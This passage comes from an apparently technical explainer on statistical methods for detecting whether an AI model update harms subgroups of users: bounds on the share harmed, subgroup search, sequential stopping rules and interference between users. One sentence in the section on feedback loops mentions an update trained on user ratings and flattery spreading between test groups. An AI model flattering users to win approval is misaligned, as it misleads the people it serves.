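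E[max{μ₁(X) − μ₀(X), 0}] to E[min{μ₁(X), 1 − μ₀(X)}].

(Kallus counts good outcomes, so his formulas look different.) These limits are sharp, meaning that no method could narrow them without further assumptions.

Splitting the group by a characteristic that predicts who is affected raises the lower limit on the share of users harmed. Suppose half the group are newcomers, whose event rate rises from 4% to 20%, while the rate among everyone else falls from 16% to 4%. The overall rates are still 10% and 12%, but at least 16% of the newcomers, or 8% of the group, must be harmed. The upper limit stays at 12%.

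To lower the upper limit, the company needs user characteristics that predict the event itself. Suppose a tenth of the group has the event 91% of the time under the old model and 93% under the update, while the rates for the rest are 1% and 3%. The update can harm at most 9% of the high-risk users, because the other 91% would have had the event anyway, and at most 3% of the rest. The share harmed in the whole group is then between 2% and 3.6%.

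In practice, the company has to estimate these rates, and Kallus uses cross-fitting to do this. For the lower limit, an algorithm predicts which held-out users belong to groups that the update harms. The company then estimates the average effect among those users from their actual outcomes and multiplies it by their share of the sample. The algorithm's mistakes tend to make the lower limit too low and the upper limit too high, so both are still valid in a large randomised test. The confidence intervals are accurate in large samples if the algorithm learns quickly enough and not too many users are close to the line between harm and benefit.

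Kallus ran a simulation with seven characteristics and varied how well they predicted the outcome. The range was 0 to 50% when the characteristics had no predictive value, and it shrank to a single value of 25% when they were highly predictive.

Kallus's real example is a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people, in which he considered the effect of replacing a private programme with a public one on finding work within six months. According to Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, the change would raise the employment rate by 1.22 percentage points (90% interval −0.35 to 2.8), a relative increase of 4.9%. This implies that about 25% found work under the private programme, so without data on people's characteristics, the share harmed could be anything from zero to about 25%. Using those characteristics narrowed the range only somewhat, but Kallus found that its lower limit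 was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The change must therefore harm some people, although its average effect looks neutral or slightly good.

From the same data, Kallus also concluded with 90% confidence that the average effect was negative in a group containing 56% of the job seekers. This doesn't mean that the change would harm 56% of them, since it could only harm those who would have found work under the private programme, about 25%. He took the 56% from pointwise intervals for a hundred group sizes, so the 90% confidence may be overstated. When he used only four characteristics, he found no significant risk.

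A uniform band also gives a lower limit on the share of users harmed. For a yes/no event, the average effect in a group is the share harmed minus the share helped, so the share harmed is at least as large as the average effect. If a company certifies an increase of 2 percentage points in the top 10%, the update harmed at least 2% of that group, or 0.2% of all users. Because the band covers every group size at once, the company can choose the group that gives the highest lower limit as a share of all users. The flat boundary is very wide for small groups, but it suits this purpose because its width as a share of all users is the same at every group size, about 0.055% in the earlier test of a million people.

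### Can group averages miss provable harm?

The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argued that searching for harmful averages could miss harm that an analysis of individuals would reveal. In their hypothetical example, a drug reduces men's death rate by 28 percentage points in a randomised trial. Adding data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug proves that 21% of all men would die if they took it but live if they did not.

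In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that the same harm can be seen in the added data as a group average. Among men who would not have chosen the drug, it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points. (We can infer from the numbers that these are 30% of the men, and 70% of 30% is 21%.) They prove that, in this setting, the data show individual harm exactly when they show a harmful average in some identifiable group.

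For a yes/no outcome, then, a company can look for harmful group averages without losing any proof of harm, as long as it examines the right groups. The example also suggests it is useful to record whether users would have chosen the update themselves.

### Outcomes with more than two levels

Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, describe similar limits for ordinal outcomes, which have ordered levels such as no, mild and severe distress. For each level j, the company compares how many users reach it under the two models. The share harmed is at least the largest value of

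P(Y(1) ≥ j) − P(Y(0) ≥ j),

and at most the smallest value of

P(Y(0) < j) + P(Y(1) > j).

The upper limit holds because anyone the update makes worse off must be either below level j with the old model or above it with the new one.

Suppose 60% of users have no distress under the old model, 30% have mild distress and 10% have severe distress. Under the update, the shares are 75%, 10% and 15%. If we score these levels 0, 1 and 2, average distress falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But the share of users with severe distress rises by 5 percentage points, so the update makes at least 5% of users worse off, and possibly as many as 25%. A confidence band for the average score might not show this harm, so a company should also consider a band for severe distress.

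Gabriel and colleagues extend the limits to trials in which some people don't take the treatment they were assigned, and to data without random assignment. Without random assignment, the lower limit is always zero if unmeasured differences could affect both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Proving from ordinary usage records that an update harmed anyone would then require further assumptions.

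### Assuming that the two outcomes are related

A company can narrow the range further if it is willing to assume something about the correlation between a user's two potential outcomes. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, show that for a yes/no event this correlation, ρ, determines the share harmed:

h = p₁(1 − p₀) − ρ√[p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)].

In the example with event rates of 10% and 12%, this gives:

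| Correlation | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| −0.12 (lowest possible) | 12% |
| 0 | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% |
| 0.90 (highest possible) | 2% |

A positive correlation between a person's outcomes under the two treatments is often plausible, since someone in poor health tends to do badly under either. Wu and colleagues studied records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery. They estimated that the procedure raised the death rate by 5.5 percentage points and harmed between 7.4% and 29.0% of patients. Assuming that the correlation was not negative reduced the upper limit to 20.7%. Their estimates also assume that the 72 recorded characteristics account for why doctors chose the procedure.

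For a rare event the assumption achieves much less. In the table, it only reduces the upper limit from 12% to 10.8%.

### Does a benefit to one user offset harm to another?

People who think benefits to some users can offset harms to others would decide by the group average and could ignore the fraction of users harmed, which the average hides. Those who disagree would want to know how many people an update harms, even if it helps more people.

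One argument for relying on averages is that chance alone can make some users count as harmed and others as helped. Suppose every user in the group has a 10% risk of the event under the old model and a 12% risk under the update, and chance decides independently under each model who has it. The update raises everyone's risk equally, yet 10.8% of users count as harmed because they would have the event only under the update, and 8.8% count as helped because they would have it only under the old model. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so some of the hidden fraction in a real test could also be due to chance.

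Gelman and Mikhaeil show how counting such people can lead to a bad decision. A player can choose between two games of Russian roulette, with a 1/6 or a 1/7 chance of death. If the outcomes are independent, switching to the safer game "saves" the player with probability 6/42 and "kills" the player with probability 5/42. A rule that counts a death caused as twice as bad as a life saved is good would reject the switch:

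0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21.

They accept that the rule could make sense if fixed traits decided who dies. In their example, one snakebite antidote fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have a different condition. Switching antidotes would then sacrifice particular people to save others.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that counting the people harmed ignores how badly each is harmed and can produce circular rankings. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients compared with no treatment. A company could likewise approve a series of updates, each because it helps at least as many users as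 it harms, and end up with a model that is worse for most users than the original. Ranking the models by average utility avoids this, but the company has to decide how bad each outcome is.

Others object that an average treats a population as one person. In the usual approach, Kallus writes, a policymaker chooses between lotteries over people's outcomes, when "we should worry about the individuals, not the policymaker". A user who loses a job because of an update does not benefit from another user's promotion. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) express the medical principle of "do no harm" by counting it as worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to withhold a treatment that would have saved one. They show that the expected value of a decision then depends on the hidden fraction, so data can't determine that value exactly.

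Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give the most developed defence of this view in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. (Kosuke Imai is also one of the two developers of the uniform band.) They prove that giving harm extra weight satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice if preferences are about what would have happened under each option as well as what did happen. They concede that pairwise comparisons based only on actual outcomes can still be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

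They also apply the roulette numbers to a bail decision. In this example, setting cash bail instead of releasing defendants would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of them and cause one for about 12%. They argue that a judge could reasonably refuse to impose bail, because harm caused by state coercion may matter more than crime prevented. If so, the roulette case is absurd because it applies this weighting in the wrong setting.

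A group average can hide users who reliably do worse under the update if stable traits determine who has the event, but not if chance does, because then there is no separate group of harmed users. An ordinary test can't show how much of the hidden fraction is due to stable traits and how much to chance.

The two views agree, though, about any certified group with a tolerance of zero or more, because such a group suffers more harm than benefit in total and giving harm extra weight only strengthens the case against the update. They can disagree about groups that improve on average. Suppose the event rate falls from 12% to 10%, so the share helped is 2 points larger than the share harmed. If harm counts double, the update is worth having only if it harms less than 2% of the group, but the data are consistent with any share from zero to 10%. A company that gives harm extra weight should therefore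 look within this group for smaller groups that are harmed on average, since finding each one raises the lower limit on the share harmed.

### What a company can say about one user

For a user in a certified group, the company can say, with the band's stated confidence, that the update harmed the group's members on average by at least the certified amount. For a yes/no event, it can also say that the certified amount is a minimum for the share of the group that the update harmed.

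A group average does not show that the update harmed a particular user, or even that it probably did. In the group with event rates of 10% without the update and 12% with it, the chance that the update harmed a randomly chosen member is between 2% and 12%. The user may have benefited, or may be one of the unaffected people whom the largest-group rule tends to add.

Knowing that a user had the bad event under the update helps in judging whether the update caused it, but often not enough. If the event rate rose from 10% to 12%, between 2/12 and all of the users who had the event under the update would have avoided it under the old model. The chance that the update caused a given user's event is therefore between 17% and 100%. If the rate had instead risen from 10% to 25%, the lower limit would be 15/25, or 60%. The company could then say that the update caused most of these events, but it could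 not tell which ones.

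## Other procedures for finding a harmed group or stopping a test early

The uniform band needs a score trained on other data, and it is valid for one analysis at a planned time. Some procedures search for the harmed group in the test data itself, without a separately trained score, so the group doesn't have to be at the top of a ranking. Others let a company check for harm while the test is still running.

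### Chiseling

A sculptor removes stone a little at a time and can't put it back. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, treat a group of users in the same way. The company supplies the test data, a tolerance *a* and a permitted error rate, but no finished score. The candidate group is at first the whole sample, and the procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Decide how much of the error rate to spend on the current group, and test whether its average harm is above *a*. If it is, stop and report the group.
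2. Otherwise, use the people already outside the group to predict who inside it is least likely to be harmed.
3. Remove a few of those people, reveal their outcomes and update the predictions.

The group includes everyone at the start, so the company can begin by revealing a random part of the sample or by relying on what it learned from earlier tests.

The procedure works because the outcomes inside the group have not affected where its boundary is drawn. Suppose the group is everyone who joined in the past 60 days, and the outcomes outside it suggest that only people who joined in the past 30 days are harmed. The company can move the boundary to 30 days, and the remaining users can still be treated as a fresh random sample of people who joined in that period, even if the guess was wrong.

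Ordinary data splitting trains a score once and then tests the group it selects, whereas chiseling keeps learning from the people it removes. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulated trials, with 1,500 people, this continued learning alone improved the best result by 38%, measured as the group's size multiplied by how far its average effect exceeded the tolerance.

The company can test several groups along the way. If it spends α₀, α₁ and so on, the total must satisfy

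1 − (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)… ≤ α.

Successive groups contain mostly the same people, so treating the tests as unrelated would be wasteful. A failed test also carries information: it puts a ceiling on the average in the larger group and so, once the removed users' outcomes are known, on the average in the smaller one. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5 standard errors above the tolerance and the company spends 2.5% on the next test. The usual threshold would be 1.96 standard errors, which the group could never reach. The correct threshold is

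Φ⁻¹(0.975 × Φ(1.5)) ≈ 1.34,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A group at the tolerance that is known to be below 1.5 has a 2.5% chance of being above 1.34.

In a large randomised test, chiseling has at most an α chance of reporting a group whose average harm is at or below *a*. Like the band, it requires independent draws from the population, and it also assumes that outcomes are not very extreme. But the guarantee holds for any prediction algorithm and any number of user characteristics, even if the average effect changes abruptly from one kind of user to the next. The company has to set a minimum group size in advance.

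Cheng and colleagues compared chiseling with a method they describe as representative of Li and Imai's and two older ones. This method trains a score on part of the data and tests ten nested groups at once on the rest. In simulated trials with 100 characteristics, where the treatment helped between 1% and 50% of people, chiseling's groups at its best setting had a value 20% to 59% higher than the next-best method's. This is good evidence that chiseling uses a limited sample more efficiently, but the comparison did not test the band itself.

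They also analysed a survey experiment with 36,501 Americans. Support for government spending was about 35 percentage points higher when the question called it "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". With a tolerance of 45 points, chiseling found a group of about 4% of respondents in which the difference was 50 points. On smaller samples from the survey, its best results were 32% to 141% better than the next-best method's.

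Chiseling should do better than the band when the company has no good score and the test is too small to spare much training data. Suppose a company ranks people by how much they use a chatbot, but the update harms newcomers on mobile phones, who are spread evenly through the ranking. Every top fraction then has the same average effect as the whole sample, so the band can't single out the harmed group. Chiseling could isolate that group by removing long-standing users and then desktop users. The company can also restrict chiseling to groups defined by a range for each characteristic, which are easy to describe.

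The disadvantage of chiseling is that it gives the company much less information than the band. The basic procedure reports one group, with a guarantee that its average harm is above a tolerance chosen beforehand. In the survey, the guarantee covered the 45 points, not the estimated 50. The band gives a bound for every top fraction, and the company can change the tolerance afterwards. Chiseling also requires that the analyst not know the outcomes inside the group, which may be hard at a company where a dashboard shows everyone's results.

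### Requiring harm throughout the group

Both the band and chiseling certify an average, so a reported group can include many unaffected people. Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials*, aim for a stronger guarantee:

P(E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] ≥ a for every x in the selected group) ≥ 1 − α.

Every combination of characteristics in the group must have an expected effect of at least *a*. The earlier group, in which three quarters of users were unaffected, would not qualify if the recorded characteristics distinguished those users from the rest. The guarantee is about expected effects, so the update could still affect two people with the same characteristics differently.

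Earlier work that Müller and colleagues cite proved that, with continuous characteristics, a method that controls this error for all possible data will often select almost nobody. They therefore offer two methods, each with its own additional assumptions.

The first procedure assumes that the expected outcome, possibly after a transformation, is a weighted sum of the characteristics. It fits this model, computes a confidence band over all combinations of characteristics, and selects the combinations whose lower bound is at least *a*.

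The second, isotonic subgroup selection, assumes only that the expected outcome always rises (or always falls) with a characteristic. Suppose expected harm rises with hours of use. The method first tests the heaviest user by examining people with slightly lower use, because if their expected harm is above the tolerance, the heaviest user's must be too. It then moves to the next-heaviest user and stops at the first test that fails to show harm above the tolerance. Because it stops there, each test can use the full error rate.

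For a yes/no outcome, a threshold of 50% and an error rate of 10%, a user passes if all five nearest people had the event, or eight of the nearest nine, or 64 of the nearest 100. With several characteristics, users have no single order from highest to lowest, so the method must divide the error rate among them and tends to select smaller groups.

To find treatment effects, Müller and colleagues replace the outcome with an estimate of each person's effect, similar to the band's pseudo-outcomes but adjusted using predictions. They say that exact guarantees are then difficult, so the evidence comes from simulations with 125 to 1,000 patients. In these simulations, the isotonic method controlled its error rate, but the weighted-sum method sometimes far exceeded the limit when its model was wrong.

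In a related simulation of side effects, the weighted-sum method's error rate approached 100% in large samples, although very few of the patients it selected were wrongly included. This is because the error rate counts an analysis as a failure if the selected group includes even one wrong combination of characteristics. A company might accept this method if it can tolerate a few wrongly included users, but not if it wants to make a claim about every user.

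The real example uses data from 247 patients in a drug programme, 27 of whom had a particular adverse event. Müller and colleagues looked for patients with at least an 80% chance of avoiding it, who might not need monitoring after a dose. Both methods selected patients with low values of a measure related to drug exposure, but the isotonic method selected fewer. The analysis estimated risk under treatment and had no comparison group.

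These methods suit a company that has good reason to think harm rises steadily with one or two known characteristics and wants to avoid flagging unaffected people. They would be a poor choice for an update that mainly harms moderate users, because harm would then rise and later fall as use increases.

### Searching for groups with short descriptions

Forest search looks for harmed groups that a company could describe in a sentence, such as people who joined in the past month and use a phone. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, apply it to every sufficiently large group defined by at most two conditions. The method estimates the treatment effect in each group, then estimates how often the harm would appear in both halves if the group were randomly split in two. By default, this must happen in at least 90% of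 splits.

Nobody has to carry out the splits. León and Anderson show that in large samples, the requirement is the same as

estimated harm − 1.645 × standard error ≥ c,

where *c* is the level at which an effect counts as harmful. Replication across half-splits therefore sounds more demanding than it is, since it amounts to a pointwise 5% test. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, make the general point that a stable group is useful evidence but does not by itself have a valid confidence interval.

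The number of groups makes this a serious problem. With 20 characteristics, each cut at one point, there are 40 groups with one cut and 760 with two. If the update affected nobody and *c* were zero, about 40 of these 800 groups would pass on average. León and Anderson therefore calculate how large the strongest result among all the candidates is likely to be by chance and can raise the cutoff accordingly. They control the chance of declaring a harmed group when the treatment benefits every candidate group by at least a specified amount. A company that wanted the same control for updates with no effect would have to set that amount to zero.

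They also compared rules for choosing among the groups that pass. In simulated trials, a planted group suffered events at 1.5 or 1.75 times the usual rate:

| Rule | Share of harmed patients included | Share of other patients left out | Size relative to the true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 84–90% | 36–47% | 2.8–3.4 times |
| Largest group with at least 80% of the maximum effect | less than the largest-group rule | 91–96% | 1.12–1.19 times |
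| Smallest group | 24–36% | 91–96% | 0.61–0.77 times |

The first rule has the same weakness as the largest-group rule for the band, in that it includes most of the harmed patients by including most of the trial. León and Anderson prefer the second rule. A company using the band could do something similar by choosing the largest group whose lower bound is close to the highest lower bound, since the band's guarantee holds however the company chooses the group.

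Forest search gives bounds for the selected group and for everyone else, which would help a company that wants to release an update only to the remaining users. The bounds are accurate in large samples if one candidate group clearly stands out. When several are nearly tied, León and Anderson can only limit the error. The method has an advantage over a ranking if two cuts describe the harmed group well, but it may miss harm that depends on many characteristics together.

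Some companies will have released an update without a randomised test and will have only ordinary usage records. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, match each treated person with similar untreated people and group the matched sets by their characteristics. They allow for hidden differences between matched people, using a number Γ to limit their size. With Γ = 2, either person in a matched pair could be up to twice as likely as the other to have been the treated one.

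Their procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported groups in which the treatment had no effect. This allows some mistakes in a long list of groups, whereas the band limits the chance of any mistake. The procedure rejects the hypothesis that the treatment affected nobody in a group, so a reported group is not necessarily harmed on average. In a study of college education and earnings, the procedure found more groups than the methods Gui and colleagues compared it with. For a randomised test, the band supports a more useful claim and doesn't require a guess about Γ.

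### Why daily looks raise the error rate

Companies usually watch a test's results as they arrive and want to stop quickly if the update is harming users. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) explains why stopping this way invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, which requires a sample size fixed beforehand. Each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm caused by random variation, and a company that stops at the first alarm never sees the later data that might have cancelled it out.

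An analyst who keeps checking every day will eventually find a day on which the whole sample looks harmed, even if the update affects nobody. The uniform band does not prevent this, because its 5% error rate covers all group sizes but only one day.

The simplest remedy is to plan a few looks and divide the error rate among them, as a company can do with several outcomes. With five looks, it would compute a 99% band at each. This table shows the cost for a flat boundary, along with the false alarm rate of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval for the overall average if nobody corrects for the looks:

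| Equally spaced looks | False alarms without correction | Error rate for each band | Multiplier for the flat band | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.96 | none |
| 5 | 14% | 1% | 2.58 | 31% |
| 10 | 19% | 0.5% | 2.81 | 43% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.25% | 3.02 | 54% |

With ten looks, the company needs about twice as many users to get a final band as narrow as that of a single analysis. It can reduce the number of extra users by giving most of the error rate to the last look. The early bands are then wide because their error rates are small and few users have finished the test. They could still detect severe harm, which is the main reason for stopping early.

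The company has to choose the times of the looks and the shares in advance. If someone adds a look because complaints are rising, the timing depends on the outcomes and the calculation no longer applies. The company can retrain the score between looks, but it must exclude from later bands anyone whose outcomes it uses for training.

### CLASH and harm to a minority

Medical trials have long used stopping tests, which require stronger evidence at earlier checks. These tests usually examine the average over all participants, so they can miss harm to a small group. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated an experiment with 2,000 people and one check halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of them by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else. A common stopping test ended the experiment less than 20% of the time.

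By the halfway check, about 100 of the harmed people had taken part, 50 in each arm. The standard error of the difference between the arms in this group is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a test restricted to the group would typically find an effect of five standard errors. Including the other 900 people in the test dilutes this effect.

Adam and colleagues' method, CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously), tries to come close to that restricted test without knowing who is harmed. It needs each participant's characteristics, treatment and outcome, and a small number δ that reflects the smallest harm worth detecting. At each check, it has two stages:

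1. Predict each person's treatment effect with a model that was not trained on that person's outcome, and turn the prediction into a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Run an ordinary stopping test in which people with higher weights count for more.

If the predicted effect is τ̂ and its standard error is σ̂, the weight is

w = 1 − Φ((δ − τ̂)/σ̂).

This is roughly the probability that the person's effect is larger than δ. With δ = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.2, someone with a predicted harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, and someone with a predicted effect of zero gets 0.31. As the data accumulate and the standard errors shrink, the second weight falls towards zero.

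In large samples, CLASH behaves like a test on the harmed people alone, and if the treatment harms no group, the chance of stopping goes to zero. Both results require that the predicted effects become accurate for everyone and that δ is smaller than any real harm, whereas the band's guarantee holds even if the score is useless. CLASH also doesn't certify how large the harm is, so it is better suited to detecting harm than to describing a harmed group.

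Adam and colleagues ran simulations with 4,000 people and checks after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. In the simulations with harm, the harmed group made up between 12.5% and 50% of participants. CLASH stopped these trials more often than the same tests applied to everyone. In many settings, it also stopped them more often than SUBTLE, an earlier method for mixed populations. For large harms, it did about as well as a test run with the harmed group already identified. When nobody was harmed, it did not stop more often than the alternatives. It did less well with samples of about 200 people and with 500 characteristics.

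They also applied CLASH to a technology company's 2022 A/B test of a software update. Of the published examples here, this is the closest to a model update. It had 500,000 participants in eight regions, and the outcome was a confidential measure of bad user experience. The update made this measure much worse in one region, slightly worse in three and better in two, with no significant effect in the other two. With a check after every 20,000 participants, the methods stopped at these points:

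| Method | Participants when it stopped |
|---|---|
| CLASH | 40,000 |
| Test on the worst-affected region only | 40,000 |
| Ordinary test on everyone | 60,000 |
| SUBTLE | 80,000 |

Roughly half of the participants received the update, so stopping 20,000 participants earlier would have spared about 10,000 people from it. When Adam and colleagues shuffled the order of participants 1,000 times, CLASH stopped at the same check as the test on the worst region in 62.6% of the shuffles.

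This was a fairly easy case because the harm showed in the average, where the ordinary test also detected it, and region was the only recorded characteristic. Harm from an AI model update might depend on a combination of characteristics that is harder to learn.

### Tests for continuous monitoring

A company that wants to check the test results at any time can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. The uniform band gives the same kind of guarantee across group sizes.

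Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus (2026), in *GAAVI*, extend this approach to differences between users. They want to know whether the treatment affects any kind of person, and they compute a running total,

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₜφₜ.

Each φ is a rough estimate of one person's treatment effect. The weight *w* is larger in magnitude when the predicted effect is larger or less noisy, and it is negative when the predicted effect is a benefit. The predictions use only people who arrived earlier. If the treatment affects nobody, the total has no tendency to rise or fall. If it does have effects and the predictions are roughly right, the weights tend to have the same sign as the effects, so the total rises. The test raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average of these terms rises above zero.

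After a minimum number of users, the procedure approximately controls the false alarm rate at all later times, even if the predictions are poor. This is an important advantage over CLASH. However, an alarm means only that some group is affected, possibly for the better. A company could apparently test for harm instead by making every weight positive, since an update that harms no group would then never raise the total on average. Cho and colleagues do not test this version.

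Cho and colleagues' original test was compared with other methods on simulated data and on the French job-counselling experiment that Kallus had used to study hidden harm. All the methods kept false alarms within the 10% limit over 10,000 observations. One alternative, which divided people into fixed groups and corrected for the number of groups, did best in one case where the groups matched the real differences. When a group mixed people with opposite effects, this method could miss those effects completely. Only Cho and colleagues' test had a consistently high chance of detection.

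Fixed groups are still attractive if a company already knows which ones it cares about. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) runs a separate sequential test for each group and finds that correcting for many groups lengthens the wait only modestly. Cho and colleagues find that, for very small error rates α, the number of users needed is proportional to log(1/α). On that basis, watching 100 groups with a combined error rate of 5% would require about 2.5 times as many users as watching one. For tests with many user characteristics, *A penalized online sequential test of heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) proposes a penalised regression method that also lets the company stop as soon as it detects an effect.

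In a live test, someone who sends a chatbot fifty requests provides fifty related results, and treating them as results from fifty independent people would make the evidence look stronger than it is. *CAQ* (Lu and Oh, 2026) allows for this when monitoring quantiles, such as the response time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed. Some outcomes also take time to appear, and the update may change how long they take. If it does, the order in which results arrive depends on the treatment, so *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) builds its confidence sequences around calendar time instead of the number of results so far.

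Nobody seems to have published a version of Li and Imai's band that is valid at every moment as well as at every group size. A company might therefore use a sequential test as an alarm and the band to describe who was harmed. It shouldn't compute the band from the monitored users when the alarm goes off, because their outcomes determined when that happened. One solution is to keep a random part of the test users out of the monitoring and compute the band on them. Their outcomes would not affect when the test stopped, but the band would be wider because it used fewer people.

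## When users affect one another

The uniform band relies on the no-interference assumption, which Li and Imai state for a test as a whole. If a user gets the same model under two different assignments of models to all users, that user's outcome must be the same under both.

Without this assumption, Y(1) and Y(0) are no longer single numbers. In a team of ten, a user's nine colleagues could have any of 2⁹ = 512 combinations of the two models, and the user's outcome could differ with each. The effect of the update on that user then depends on who else has it, so a test in which half of users have the update may not show what would happen if everyone had it.

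### Where a model update could cause interference

Someone with an updated model may send longer reports or buggier code to colleagues who still have the old one. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams produced material with AI faster than they could evaluate it together. One participant wrote that "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work." An update could burden people who don't have it in a similar way, but the pilot did not estimate any causal effect.

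Users may also compete with one another. Sellers and jobseekers can use chatbots to write listings and applications, and an update that improves one seller's listings may draw buyers away from another's. Experiments on ordinary marketplaces have measured this kind of interference.

The two models may also run on the same computers. If the updated model needed more computation for each answer, people on the old model could plausibly wait longer too. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes a system that Meta's engineers built to cope with limited capacity and sudden peaks in demand for language models, but it does not measure this effect.

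Feedback from one group can also change what the other group receives. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) explains how this happens in video recommendation. If the new algorithm recommends more long videos, the pooled data contain more viewing of them, and a prediction model trained on those data changes the recommendations in both groups. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* studies the resulting error, known as symbiosis bias.

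How much this matters depends on the test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers the problem plausible but limited in its own field experiment, because only 10% of users were treated and the platform retrained its models in batches. Chatbots could have a similar feedback loop, since OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the April 2025 update. If a company retrained both models on everyone's ratings during a test, flattery that pleased one group could spread to the other group's model. This can't happen if both models stay fixed until the test ends.

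No published experiment seems to have measured any of these routes for an AI model update. The measured effects come from marketplaces and social networks, and the rest are inferred from how people and systems work.

### A test that shows half the harm

Suppose an update directly harms each user who has it by 2 points. It also harms every user, on either model, by 2 points times the share of users who have the update. In a half-and-half test, the average harm is

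2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 points with the updated model, and 2 × 0.5 = 1 point with the old one.

The test shows a difference of 2 points. After a full release, everyone would be 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 points worse off than if the company had never released the update. The test therefore shows half of the harm, and adding more users would only make the estimate of 2 more precise.

The spillover does not show up in the difference between the two averages because it raises both equally. If the update's only effect were to slow the service down for everyone, the difference would be zero and the band would show no harm.

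Competition can have the opposite effect, leading the band to certify a harm that the full release would not cause. Suppose an update writes weaker product listings, and buyers move to sellers whose listings are better. In a test that gives the update to half the sellers, each seller with it might lose five sales a month and each seller without it might gain five, for a difference of ten. After a full release, all the listings would be equally weak, and if buyers still bought as much as before, sellers would lose no sales on average.

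### How spillover can reverse the ranking

Spillover causes more trouble for the band when it affects some users more than others. Suppose half of users work alone and half work in teams. The update directly harms solo users by 3 points and team members by 1 point. Spillover harms team members by a further 6 points times the share of their colleagues who have the update.

| | People who work alone | People in teams |
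|---|---|---|
| Harm with the updated model, half-and-half test | 3 | 4 |
| Harm with the old model, half-and-half test | 0 | 3 |
| Difference that the test shows | 3 | 1 |
| Harm after a full release | 3 | 7 |

An effect score trained on this test would rank people who work alone above people in teams, although a full release would harm people in teams more than twice as much. With a tolerance of 4 points, the company would probably certify nobody. A baseline risk score trained on records from before the test might rank users better, but the evaluation would still compare team members who had all been harmed by the spillover.

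In *Qini Curve Estimation under Clustered Network Interference*, Karlsson, van den Akker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem for the Qini curve, which is closely related to the band's curve. It shows the total gain from treating the people or items with the highest scores, as the number treated increases. In their simulated online shop, the treatment could be a discount on an item. Each buyer bought at most one item, so a discount could take a sale from another item instead of creating a new one.

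The usual estimate of the curve was biased under all three formulas for buyers' choices. The bias grew with the number of items each buyer saw and was concentrated where the curve covered a large share of items.

Karlsson and colleagues also used the curves to compare seven scores of decreasing quality. Ignoring interference had little effect on this comparison under two of the formulas. Under the third, the estimated order had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.85 with the true order. A company that ignores interference may therefore still be able to tell a good score from a bad one, but put the cutoff in the wrong place.

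### What a user-level test still estimates

A test that randomises users separately still measures something useful. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, call it the expected average treatment effect. If Z₋ᵢ describes which models everyone except user i received, it is the average over users of

E[Yᵢ(1; Z₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0; Z₋ᵢ)].

This is the effect of switching one user to the updated model while everyone else keeps their assigned model, averaged over all the assignments the test could have made. In the first example it is 2 points. It would help someone decide whether to switch models during the test, but it doesn't measure the effect of a full release.

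Sävje and colleagues prove that the usual estimates approach this effect in large tests if the amount of interference is limited, even when the company doesn't know who affects whom. The condition could fail if everyone shares the same computers or a continually retrained model, because each user could then affect all the others.

Even when the estimate is sound, the usual confidence interval may be too narrow because it doesn't account for the extra uncertainty from interference. For a single average effect, Sävje and colleagues suggest wider intervals, and *Robust Inference for the Direct Average Treatment Effect with Treatment Assignment Interference* (2025) develops another valid method.

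Each point on the band's curve can probably be interpreted similarly, as the average effect of switching one user in the top fraction while the rest of the test stays the same. But Li and Imai's proof would no longer guarantee the band's coverage.

Estimating the effect of a full release, meaning the difference between giving everyone the update and giving it to nobody, is harder. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof that, under conditions like theirs, no method can do this reliably, even if the company knows who affects whom. To estimate this effect, the company needs stronger assumptions, usually together with a different test design.

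### Randomising whole teams or networks

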